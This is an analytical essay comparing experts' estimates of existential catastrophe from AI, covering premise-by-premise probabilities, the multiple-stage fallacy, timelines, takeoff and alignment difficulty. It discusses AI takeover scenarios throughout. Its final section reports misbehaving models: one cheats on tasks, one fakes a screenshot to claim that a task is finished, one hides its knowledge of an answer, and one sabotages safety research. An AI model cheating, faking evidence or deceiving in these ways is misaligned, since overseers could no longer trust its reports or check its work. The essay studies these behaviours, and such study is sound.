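Carlsmith replied that competition among powerful agents doesn't necessarily protect weaker ones. Humans constantly compete with each other, and no single human has taken over the world, but chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. He imagined several AI systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They might limit one another's power while humans could no longer compete with any of them. Missiles also wouldn't be much help against a system that needed few chips once it was trained, had hidden copies of itself or had a government's protection.

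This is a good answer to the claim that having many AI systems is enough for safety. But it doesn't show that people would lose, since Aschenbrenner also expects them to have useful AI on their side. Carlsmith thought that narrower systems might not be as capable as APS systems, and that people who couldn't align an AI might not be able to make it fight for them either. Both men were guessing about the relative power of systems that didn't exist in 2021, so it isn't surprising that their estimates differed, at 20% and 40%.

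### From Carlsmith's 5% to Soares's 69%

Carlsmith's total is the product of his six probabilities, so replacing them with Soares's one at a time shows how much each difference matters. Each replacement multiplies the total by Soares's probability divided by Carlsmith's. Together, the six replacements multiply it by 13.4, which gives Soares's total.

| Premise replaced | Carlsmith | Soares | Factor | Total so far | Share of the gap |
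|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 5.1% | |
| Timelines | 65% | 85% | 1.31 | 6.7% | 10% |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.25 | 8.4% | 9% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 2.25 | 18.9% | 31% |
| Serious failures | 65% | 95% | 1.46 | 27.6% | 15% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 2.38 | 65.6% | 33% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 | 69.0% | 2% |

The last column comes from counting doublings. A factor of 13.4 is about 3.75 doublings. Soares's answer on disempowerment contributes 1.25 of them, a third of the gap, and his answer on alignment difficulty contributes almost as much. (In mathematical terms, each share is the logarithm of the premise's factor divided by the logarithm of 13.4.)

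Percentage points would be misleading here. Changing the disempowerment figure adds 38 points in the table, well over half of the total rise, but only because the earlier changes had already raised the total. If it changed first, it would add only 7 points. In either case, it multiplies the total by 2.38. Odds are usually a better way to compare two people's estimates, and Soares's and Carlsmith's odds differ by a factor of 41, but the odds of the six premises don't multiply to give the odds of the total.

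Alignment difficulty, serious failures and disempowerment together account for almost four fifths of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's answers on those three and kept his own on the rest, his total would rise to 40%. If he instead adopted Soares's answers on timelines, incentives and catastrophe, it would rise only to about 9%. Soares expects developers to fail at alignment even if it is only moderately hard, because he doubts that people would respond competently.

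A shorter version of the argument, in an appendix to Carlsmith's report, gives a similar result. Its three premises cover timelines, alignment difficulty, and every step from systems in use to existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives them 65%, 35% and 20%, while Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%. Timelines again account for about a tenth of the gap, alignment difficulty for 35% and the remaining premise for 55%.

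### The multiple-stage fallacy

More fundamentally, Soares objects that Carlsmith's method tends to produce low probabilities. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A person lists many steps an event requires, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them, which makes almost any event look unlikely.

The best-known example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination. Surviving the early stages would be evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so Silver should have put his chances at the later ones well above 50%.

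A simple example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the world is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling dangerous technology, and catastrophe requires three failures. Each failure has a 10% chance in a competent world and a 90% chance in an incompetent one. On its own, each failure is 50% likely, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%, but the true chance of catastrophe is 36.5%. This is because the first failure is evidence that the world is incompetent, which raises the chance of the second to 82%, and the second raises the chance of the third to 89%.

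Carlsmith's probabilities are supposed to allow for this already, since each assumes the earlier premises are true. His report warns that people may struggle to imagine fully what they would believe if those premises were true, and Soares thinks Carlsmith made this mistake himself. Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will say about 50% at each step, which gives 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two, so Soares suspects that it reflects the method more than it reflects AI.

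Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities. He thinks the skill lies in splitting an argument at its natural divisions. If one hidden factor, such as general incompetence, would make several premises true together, it should be its own premise. He also considers three premises close to the minimum, because AI has to arrive, alignment has to be hard and people have to fail. Anyone using the method can still give each of these a high probability.

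Soares's answers support that last point, since he still got 69% with Carlsmith's six premises. Moving from three premises to six lowered his total by a factor of 1.1, and Kokotajlo's six answers imply a figure lower than his overall judgement by a factor of 1.5. Soares predicted the direction of both differences, but they are small compared with the factor of 13 between him and Carlsmith. Most of that gap therefore comes from disagreement about the premises.

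This may understate the bias for people who haven't already made up their minds. Soares and Kokotajlo knew roughly what they believed before they saw the questions. Tarsney answered 50%, 40% and 50% on alignment difficulty, serious failures and disempowerment, which could reflect either the fallacy or careful uncertainty. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked 21 superforecasters (people with excellent prediction records) very similar questions and added one about the fallacy.

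Splitting up a question can also correct people's tendency to overestimate the chance that something dramatic will happen. Asking whether each event would lead to the next usually brings their estimates down. One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the post in which Carlsmith first shared the report, said that good forecasters often use this method, but the longest chain the commenter remembered using had four steps.

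Multiplying the premises' probabilities can also miss catastrophes that happen even though one of the premises is false. Carlsmith accepted this and called his total a lower bound, but he doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he was right, including them would raise his 5% to at most 10%, still far below Soares's figure.

### Kokotajlo's check

Kokotajlo tested the 5% without using the six premises, in an argument posted under *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, the same Alignment Forum post. He put the chance of APS systems by 2035 at 60%, but thought Carlsmith would accept at least 10%. He thought catastrophe would be about 50% likely if the systems came that early, because people would have had little time to prepare. Multiplying 10% by 50% gives 5%, which equals Carlsmith's whole estimate and leaves no risk for the 35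 years after 2035.

Carlsmith rejected the 50% figure. He was less convinced that alignment would be hard, that early arrival would mean a fast takeoff, or that people would ignore the warnings they got. By his own figures, the risk is about 8% once APS systems are possible. At that rate, a 10% chance of early arrival would add less than one percentage point to his total.

The check shows what a reader has to believe to accept 5%. Anyone who gives early APS systems even a 20% chance, and agrees with Kokotajlo about how dangerous they would be, is already at 10% by 2035. The check has only two steps, so the multiple-stage fallacy can't explain why the two men disagree about it.

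### What survival requires

Soares also objected that Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, meaning that catastrophe requires every step to go wrong, and that the report has no matching argument in which survival requires every step to go right.

Carlsmith's appendix includes a version with the premises reversed to describe ways of avoiding disaster, and it gives a 95% chance of survival. Soares pointed out that this was the same argument in different words, because any one of the good outcomes was still enough. He gave an example of what he wanted instead, in which survival needed three things with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, so the chance of all three happening was only 22.5%. These numbers were not his own estimates.

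Carlsmith answered that the result depends mainly on whether people need all three to survive. For example, a fairly incompetent research community might still solve an easy version of alignment. If there was a 30% chance of surviving without all three, the overall chance of survival would be about 46%, roughly double the original figure. An argument that multiplies together the conditions for survival can therefore exaggerate the danger, just as Carlsmith's might understate it by multiplying together the conditions for catastrophe.

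Lifland had a similar worry. He thought the report should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe was very unlikely, because avoiding disaster for a while might still leave many people able to cause one. His 30% estimate was for Carlsmith's scenario, and he put the probability of any existential catastrophe from AI at about 35–40%.

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne later estimated the probability of doom from four ways in which humanity might avoid destruction by AI. In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles prevent anyone from building extremely powerful systems. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans them. In the alignment story, people build these systems, but the systems' goals don't lead them to destroy humanity. In the oversight story, people can reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy humanity. Doom requires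 all four to fail, so the philosophers multiply the probabilities that each one fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

The table below gives their examples. Each figure for a route is its chance of success if the routes to its left have failed.

| Imagined person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
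| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The pessimist's P(doom) is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their answers about each route differ only by a factor of nine. (Their chances of survival differ only by a factor of about three, although Cappelen and colleagues describe the 6,561-fold difference as a difference in the chance of survival.) Cappelen and colleagues think that the strong optimist is unreasonable, because each route faces serious problems, and that the risk is at least 5%. Even someone who is 80% confident that one kind of plateau or the other will happen would have to be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to bring P(doom) down to 5%.

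Asking about survival makes optimists explain what they expect to save us, which is better than letting them criticise one disaster story at a time. But it doesn't give Soares what he asked for, because the argument is still conjunctive about doom. Any one of the four routes is enough for survival, so doom requires all four to fail, and a person who gives each route a 50% chance gets about a 6% chance of doom.

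The similarity between 6% and Carlsmith's 5% is also misleading. Carlsmith's estimate only runs to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, long enough for small risks to accumulate and perhaps for even a strict ban to lapse. Their definition of doom also includes a drastic fall in population but excludes cases where AI systems rule over people who can still run their own lives, many of which Carlsmith would probably count as catastrophes.

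The long time span also makes it hard to treat the routes as separate. A ban that ended after thirty years would count as a failed cultural plateau, but those years might give researchers enough time to solve alignment. Someone filling in the table would need to account for this when estimating the chance that alignment succeeds after a ban has failed. Soares could reply that if alignment takes more time than a race would allow, people need both the ban and the research, so his way of counting is closer to the truth.

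## How much timelines and takeoff explain

If alignment takes more time than a race allows, the danger depends partly on when superintelligence arrives and how fast AI improves before then. People who take AI risk seriously disagree about both, sometimes by decades. Much of the spread in their estimates of catastrophe could therefore come from disagreement about dates, even if they agree about how dangerous AI is.

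### Two effects of an earlier date

Expecting powerful AI sooner raises an estimate of catastrophe risk directly, because the AI is more likely to arrive within the period the estimate covers. It also raises the estimate indirectly, because people have less time for research and preparation.

Timelines have a limited direct effect on estimates of catastrophe by a given date. Such an estimate is the chance that powerful AI arrives in time multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does, and the chance of arrival can't exceed 100%. Carlsmith put the chance of arrival at 65%, so even certainty would raise his total only from 5.1% to 7.9%. David Wallace put it at 10%, so certainty would have raised his total tenfold. Such differences in the chance of arrival mattered a lot in 2021, but they shrink as the date gets closer. If two people both think arrival within the period is at least 80% likely,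 that part of their disagreement can't make their totals differ by more than a factor of 1.25.

Timelines have little direct effect on an estimate that has no deadline. Scott Alexander thinks there is a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes unstoppable. In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he asks whether this should lower his P(doom) from 20% to about 12%. He leaves it at 20%, partly because he thinks a pause would mostly postpone the danger, and "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay."

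An estimate of the risk if anyone builds superintelligence doesn't depend on how likely it is to be built, but it can still depend on when that happens. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 60% if superintelligence arrives before 2030 and 20% if it arrives later. One thinks there is an 80% chance that it arrives before 2030, and the other thinks there is a 20% chance. Their conditional estimates are 52% and 28%, which differ by a factor of 2.8 in odds, although they agree about how dangerous it would be in either case.

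The indirect effect is also limited, because no opinion about dates could move either of these people below 20% or above 60%. Within that range, its size depends on how much they think the extra years would help. Alexander thinks P(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that had years to work and plenty of computing power than with a mediocre team rushed by its company. If his overall estimate of 20% is midway between the two cases, they are 10% and 30%, which differ by a factor of nearly four in odds. That probably overstates the effect of time alone, since the good team also has better people and more computing power. Yudkowsky, who expects current methods to fail anyway, should think a few extra years would help much less.

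### Forecasts in late 2026

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project revises its forecasts every few months. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described a world in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year for this, but their medians (the dates by which they gave it an even chance) were later.

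For a while the AI 2027 scenario seemed too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was only about 65% as fast as they had predicted. At that rate, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. As more data came in, they raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for full automation of coding then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

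The change in November was much bigger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the best human researchers in the world with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest dates, and he gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

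Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues take to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. The most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They then tried several ways of projecting the date.

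| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only the runs that match METR's speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each gain in general ability speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
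| Trend in staff reports of how much AI speeds up their own work | mid-2028 |

Most of these methods start from METR's study or from companies' reports about their own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent results. The forecasts also assume that developers don't deliberately slow down much.

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but he became less comfortable with that position. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR's evidence is only about automating AI research. People with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything, because it may require data from fields where collecting it is slow. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration, which would mean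 that less of it comes from AI speeding up its own development.

As of June, Alexander had later dates than the November forecasters. He gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Others have changed their forecasts since then, including Patel, who according to Mowshowitz now expects superintelligence by 2030. Informed people still differ by about ten years, which is easily enough for the indirect effect to matter.

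### The 2021 debate about takeoff

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of online conversations in which Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff. Christiano had argued in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, that before anyone built an AI that could do something extremely well, someone would build one that did it slightly less well, and that the weaker system would already be changing the economy. He therefore predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

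Yudkowsky expected powerful AI to arrive while the economy still looked fairly normal. He thought regulation and slow-moving institutions would keep weaker systems out of much of the economy, and then a new technique might take AI past a threshold. His main evidence was that human brains are only about three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains and similar in design, but only humans have been to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. AI developers look for useful abilities at every stage, so if an easy change could bring enormous gains, they would probably find it early, while the gains were still small.

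Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a way to test their views on takeoff against each other. Yudkowsky offered few near-term predictions because he thought both views implied similar events until shortly before the end. They did disagree about whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano said that if it happened, he might raise his probability of a hard (abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%.

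Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this result about twice as likely as Christiano had, so it should roughly double the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view. Christiano's estimate of the change, from 30% to 50%, was about right, since it multiplies the odds by 2.3. But the result is modest evidence, and Christiano had already given a hard takeoff a substantial chance.

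Later events don't fit either man's view neatly. The world economy still grows by about 3% a year, so it takes more than twenty years to double. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, Christiano's prediction about output would be wrong. But AI's abilities have grown fairly steadily, and developers have sold systems at every level. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 the best systems could do only research tasks that take a person seconds, and that by 2026 they could do tasks that take experts hours or days. AI's abilities could therefore improve smoothly during a takeoff that still seemed abrupt to people who weren't measuring them.

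Takeoff speed matters for P(doom) because a slow takeoff gives developers and governments more time to learn from failures in systems too weak to do irreparable harm. In a fast takeoff, the first serious failure might involve a system that nobody could stop.

### AI that automates AI research

People now argue less about whether a single new technique could cause a jump and more about whether AI research could speed itself up. Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, examine the feedback loop that worries Christiano, in which AI produces better AI researchers. Once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now.

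Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, which can keep progress from accelerating. Economists measure the returns to research effort with a number called *r*. If *r* is below 1, discoveries get harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. If it is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

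Other obstacles might well slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. The limited data suggest that an explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but nobody knows whether they do. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed, which seems right, but they think it is consistent with an explosion.

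The effect on safety depends on whether safety work speeds up too. AI can find and fix software flaws about as quickly as it can exploit them. It could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to patients one at a time.

Investigating an accident also takes time. One of the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in 2026 was the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, and outside investigators published a report in August. If AI had been progressing ten times as fast, it would have advanced as much during a month-long investigation as it now does in ten months, and the report would have described systems that were already outdated.

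Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One said, "It just speeds up other threat models." In seventeen interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

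The researchers interviewed disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion would happen. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles, such as AI's weakness at choosing good ideas. Company researchers said they had seen similar objections fail before. Some academics said that colleagues would regard anyone who raised the subject as a crackpot, and sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample was small and not random. The interviews also came before the acceleration that METR found, so the sceptics might answer differently now.

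Sixteen of the 25 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, and 20 considered automated research a severe risk. At least 11 must therefore have held both views, so their concern didn't depend on being confident of explosive growth.

### Two people who wrote the same scenario

*AI 2027* describes in detail how AI might take over AI research, with one ending in which companies race ahead and another in which they slow down. Its writers agreed on this story, so their estimates of the chance of catastrophe are a good test of how much timelines and takeoff explain. If views about speed explained most of the disagreement, those estimates should be close together.

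Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander worked together on AI 2027, but their estimates of the chance of catastrophe are far apart. Public lists give Kokotajlo's as 70–80%, although he said "like 70%" on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025. In the same interview, Alexander said his was "more like 20%", the lowest on the team. The odds at 70% are more than nine times the odds at 20%.

But the two figures may be for different events. Alexander said that his 20% left out oligarchy, and that many of the futures in which people survive would still be bad. Kokotajlo cited the danger of "this horrifying dictatorship or oligarchy" as one reason for his high figure. In June 2026 Alexander gave a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for people to stop would want to eliminate humanity. If that didn't happen, he saw a 30% chance that something else would permanently limit humanity's potential, such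 as partly misaligned AI, a regime with terrible values, or a war on the way to superintelligence. Together these come to 44% (20% plus 30% of the remaining 80%).

The odds at 70% are about three times the odds at 44%, so comparing estimates of the same event could remove about half of the gap, measured in doublings of the odds. Hamamoto, summarising a July 2026 interview on a company blog, says that Kokotajlo's 70% refers to a huge catastrophe in which AI systems take control, not to extinction. If that leaves out human dictators, the reduction might be smaller, because Alexander's comparable figure is somewhere between 20% and 44%.

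Timelines explain some of the remaining disagreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the team agreed on the scenario but not on its dates, and that Kokotajlo expected AGI earlier than most of the others. In 2026 Alexander still preferred Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's, which relied on a long argument that limited computing power wouldn't slow progress in algorithms. Alexander couldn't entirely follow that argument. In the future he considered most likely, AGI would arrive in 2031 and people would lose the ability to stop AI around the late 2030s or early 2040s. Kokotajlo's median estimate for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to a summary of a 2026 interview by Rodriguez and Cox.

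Alexander's figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. If adopting Kokotajlo's dates made him expect the rushed, mediocre alignment team, his 20% would rise to about 30% and his 44% to 51%. Either change would close only about a quarter of the gap with Kokotajlo's 70%, even though it assumes worse staff as well as less time.

Kokotajlo's record also suggests that modest changes in dates don't explain much. He put the chance of catastrophe at 70% in 2023, April 2025 and July 2026, although his median date for automated coding moved by more than a year within a few months of that period. He does think time matters. His team's 2026 proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, calls for about a decade of slower development, and he has reportedly said he would be much less worried about superintelligence that arrived after 2030. Perhaps moving from 2029 to 2028 makes little difference to him because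 he thinks both are too soon. Or perhaps he doesn't recalculate the 70% each time his dates change.

The two men disagree more clearly about what happens during the takeoff. Alexander thinks developers might get something like alignment by default. They train AI to succeed at tasks, which encourages it to seek power, but they also train it not to seek power in certain ways. In the scenario, the AI learns to seek power and hide it, but Alexander thinks it might instead learn the right combination of the two lessons. He also hopes that AI systems will solve alignment before people lose control of them. He told Patel he had no idea which would happen first, but that his uncertainty left a lot of room for a good outcome.

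Kokotajlo thinks a good outcome requires developers to slow down enough to solve alignment without letting China take the lead, and then requires the most powerful people involved to agree to share power. Alexander says he can think of many ways for people to win, and that all of them would have to fail for misalignment to persist. They are judging the same events in different ways, and better forecasts of when AI will arrive wouldn't tell them which way is more accurate.

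### When people agree about speed

The highest estimates depend very little on dates, since Yudkowsky and Soares's argument doesn't require powerful AI to arrive soon or its capabilities to jump suddenly. Someone who moved their forecast from 2040 to 2028 would be no closer to accepting that catastrophe is nearly certain, unless they already thought the extra twelve years would have prevented it.

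Christiano has made roughly that change since 2021, but his implied estimate of the risk from a superintelligence is still only perhaps 30–50%, or somewhat higher at full speed. He and Yudkowsky now agree that AI could soon improve very quickly, so most of the remaining gap between them must come from something else.

Timelines and takeoff explain more about the estimates of people who expect a long wait. When estimates are of catastrophe by a given date, the direct effect alone can account for a factor of ten or more. Between conditional estimates, Alexander's comparison of a rushed team with a well-prepared one suggests a factor of about four at most. A faster takeoff shouldn't add another factor of four, because much of its danger also comes from giving people less time. Multiplying the odds by four would raise an estimate from 20% to 50%, and reaching 95% would take another factor of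 19.

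## How much the difficulty of alignment explains

Much of that remaining factor of 19 could come from disagreement about how hard alignment is. In the comparison of Carlsmith's six premises, that disagreement accounted for about a third of the gap between him and Soares. Carlsmith asked for a single number, but "alignment is hard" combines several claims that people can accept separately. The table below splits that statement into four questions and shows how two imaginary people might answer them.

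| Question | Hopeful person | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Will training happen to produce goals that people can live with? | 25% | 2% |
| Can AI do most of the research needed to align a superintelligence? | 70% | 30% |
| Can people tell good research of that kind from bad? | 70% | 30% |
| Will methods that work on weaker systems also work on a superintelligence? | 70% | 30% |
| **Resulting chance of catastrophe if someone builds superintelligence** | **49%** | **95%** |

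In this simple model, people survive if training happens to produce acceptable goals. They also survive if AI can do the research, people can check it and the results hold for a superintelligence. The hopeful person gives the research a 34% chance of succeeding (70% × 70% × 70%). Multiplying the 75% chance that training doesn't produce acceptable goals by the 66% chance that the research fails gives them about a 49% chance of catastrophe. Although the pessimist doesn't rule out any of these conditions, the two people's odds of catastrophe differ by a factor of about 21.

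If the hopeful person adopted the pessimist's answer to any one question, their estimate would rise only to about 64%. Adopting all three of the pessimist's answers about research would raise it only to 73%, because training would still have a 25% chance of producing acceptable goals. A person has to be pessimistic about both training and research to be nearly certain of catastrophe.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky share

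*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) replied to the original version of *AGI Ruin* in the month it appeared, and it begins with a long list of agreements. Christiano thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly take power from people, perhaps in a sudden coup, and that the world might respond uselessly even if everyone saw the danger. In 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of rising to such a challenge, but the Covid pandemic made him less confident.

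He also accepts much of the technical argument. He doubts that developers could define any reward that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise, and he expects that AIs with many different motives would behave well in training.

Christiano agrees that people get only one critical try, but he says Yudkowsky often goes from this to claiming that nobody can learn from experiments beforehand. Researchers can reproduce the failures they fear on a small scale and study deception before it becomes dangerous. Christiano worries more that companies can sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to do this work in time. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions without making the science much harder.

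He also thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for training than natural selection, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. Careful breeding might fail only at abilities far beyond those of present humans.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also interpret past failures differently. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, tried and failed to find a formula for corrigibility, meaning an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Christiano calls this weak evidence about how hard alignment is, since society had put very little effort into it and MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. He also complains that Yudkowsky often objects to one version of a method, though future researchers can choose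 whichever version works.

Christiano writes that alignment may well be very hard, but he several times calls Yudkowsky's claims "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". Someone who mostly doesn't know how hard a problem is will give a middling estimate, so their disagreement about how confident to be could explain much of the gap between their estimates.

### Whether AI shares human concepts

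John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, explains such gaps by looking for a "delta", a small difference in one belief whose consequences account for most of the other differences between two people. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) guesses that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the world has natural categories that very different minds would all learn to use.

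If the hypothesis is false, an AI might have no concepts that closely match "human", "helpful" or "harm". Developers then couldn't give it human values, rely on it to do what they meant, or read its thoughts with much confidence. Wentworth says a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable in that case. He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right, which by itself adds 10 to 20 percentage points to his own estimate of doom.

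Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised to find the concept of an electron in an AI. He expects larger differences in concepts that depend on the mind using them. For instance, what counts as "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it, and he thinks human values and corrigibility also depend heavily on the mind. This version of his view avoids another commenter's objection that an AI with wholly alien concepts couldn't learn from human science.

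Language models give some support to Wentworth's side. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't aim people directly at spreading their genes, because people had no such concept until recently. Developers train models on human writing first, so the models understand honesty and helpfulness early on, though an AI can understand honesty without caring about it.

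Yudkowsky guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably point an AI at any chosen goal, even one it has a concept for. Wentworth doubted this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either. He hopes to use other techniques, such as finding the part of an AI that searches for plans and giving it a new target. So the two couldn't agree on what their main disagreement was, even though they were trying to find it.

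### Checking work that people could not do

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, traces his differences with Christiano to whether checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Christiano thinks it is in almost every field of research. Wentworth disagrees, and uses the objects in his house as evidence. He thinks that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Shoppers don't notice such flaws, so companies have little reason to fix them.

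He expects the same when people ask AI to do alignment research. They don't know what to look for, so the work will be bad in ways they miss. Seeing a failure may not help much either. In one of his examples, a hundred workers each make one part of a product that fails if any part is wrong. When it fails, a worker can't tell whether their own part was to blame.

Someone who shared Christiano's belief about checking would find it natural to delegate alignment to AI. They would also expect a smoother takeoff, because in a world where people notice bad software, AI would find fewer large and easy improvements. Wentworth gives almost no chance that Christiano is right, but he still thinks there is a significant chance that AI could do most of the alignment work successfully. Rejecting Christiano's belief therefore doesn't by itself bring him close to Yudkowsky.

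Commenters raised the good objection that shoppers in the household example spend only a few minutes on each purchase. A company reviewing research on which everyone's survival might depend could spend far longer, and could reject anything it didn't understand. The remaining danger is a mistake in work the reviewers are sure they understand. Another commenter suggested a closer comparison, the debate about alignment itself, in which able people have argued for years without settling who is right. That supports Wentworth, though Christiano might expect better results with superhuman debaters.

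### Models that cheat

Since 2025, the clearest misbehaviour in leading models has been reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the task's designer intended. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, describes an experiment in which METR varied the instructions for a task. With the original instructions, the model cheated in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model to use only methods the designer probably intended raised it to 95%. All the reported rates are multiples of five, so the samples may have been small and the rise could be chance, but clear instructions didn't solve the problem.

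Later models have cheated in more elaborate ways. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known answer instead of working one out. METR's review of agents in early 2026 recorded 44 incidents of overreach or deception, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. One agent faked a screenshot as evidence that it had finished a task. Another accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem and widened its stated margin of error so that its own answer wouldn't look suspiciously precise.

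Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task, in human working time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable. This is some evidence for Wentworth's view of checking, although METR did detect the cheating.

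Both Christiano and Yudkowsky expected this kind of trouble, so it does little to settle their disagreement. An optimist could point out that developers found these cases while the harm was still limited, and that making tests harder to exploit reduces cheating. A pessimist could answer that stronger models will find more ways to cheat. The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models cheat more often. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, each with an exception for one company's models, and a third in which they cheated less.

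In 2025 Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat during training also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training it on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from complex tasks. Researchers had more success with "inoculation prompting", telling the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that it is still following instructions when it cheats. Yudkowsky could say that a small flaw in the reward had corrupted the model's wider goals, while Christiano could say that researchers had found an unexpectedly simple remedy. Neither had predicted the remedy in 2022. The remedy has known gaps, and nobody understands very well why it works.

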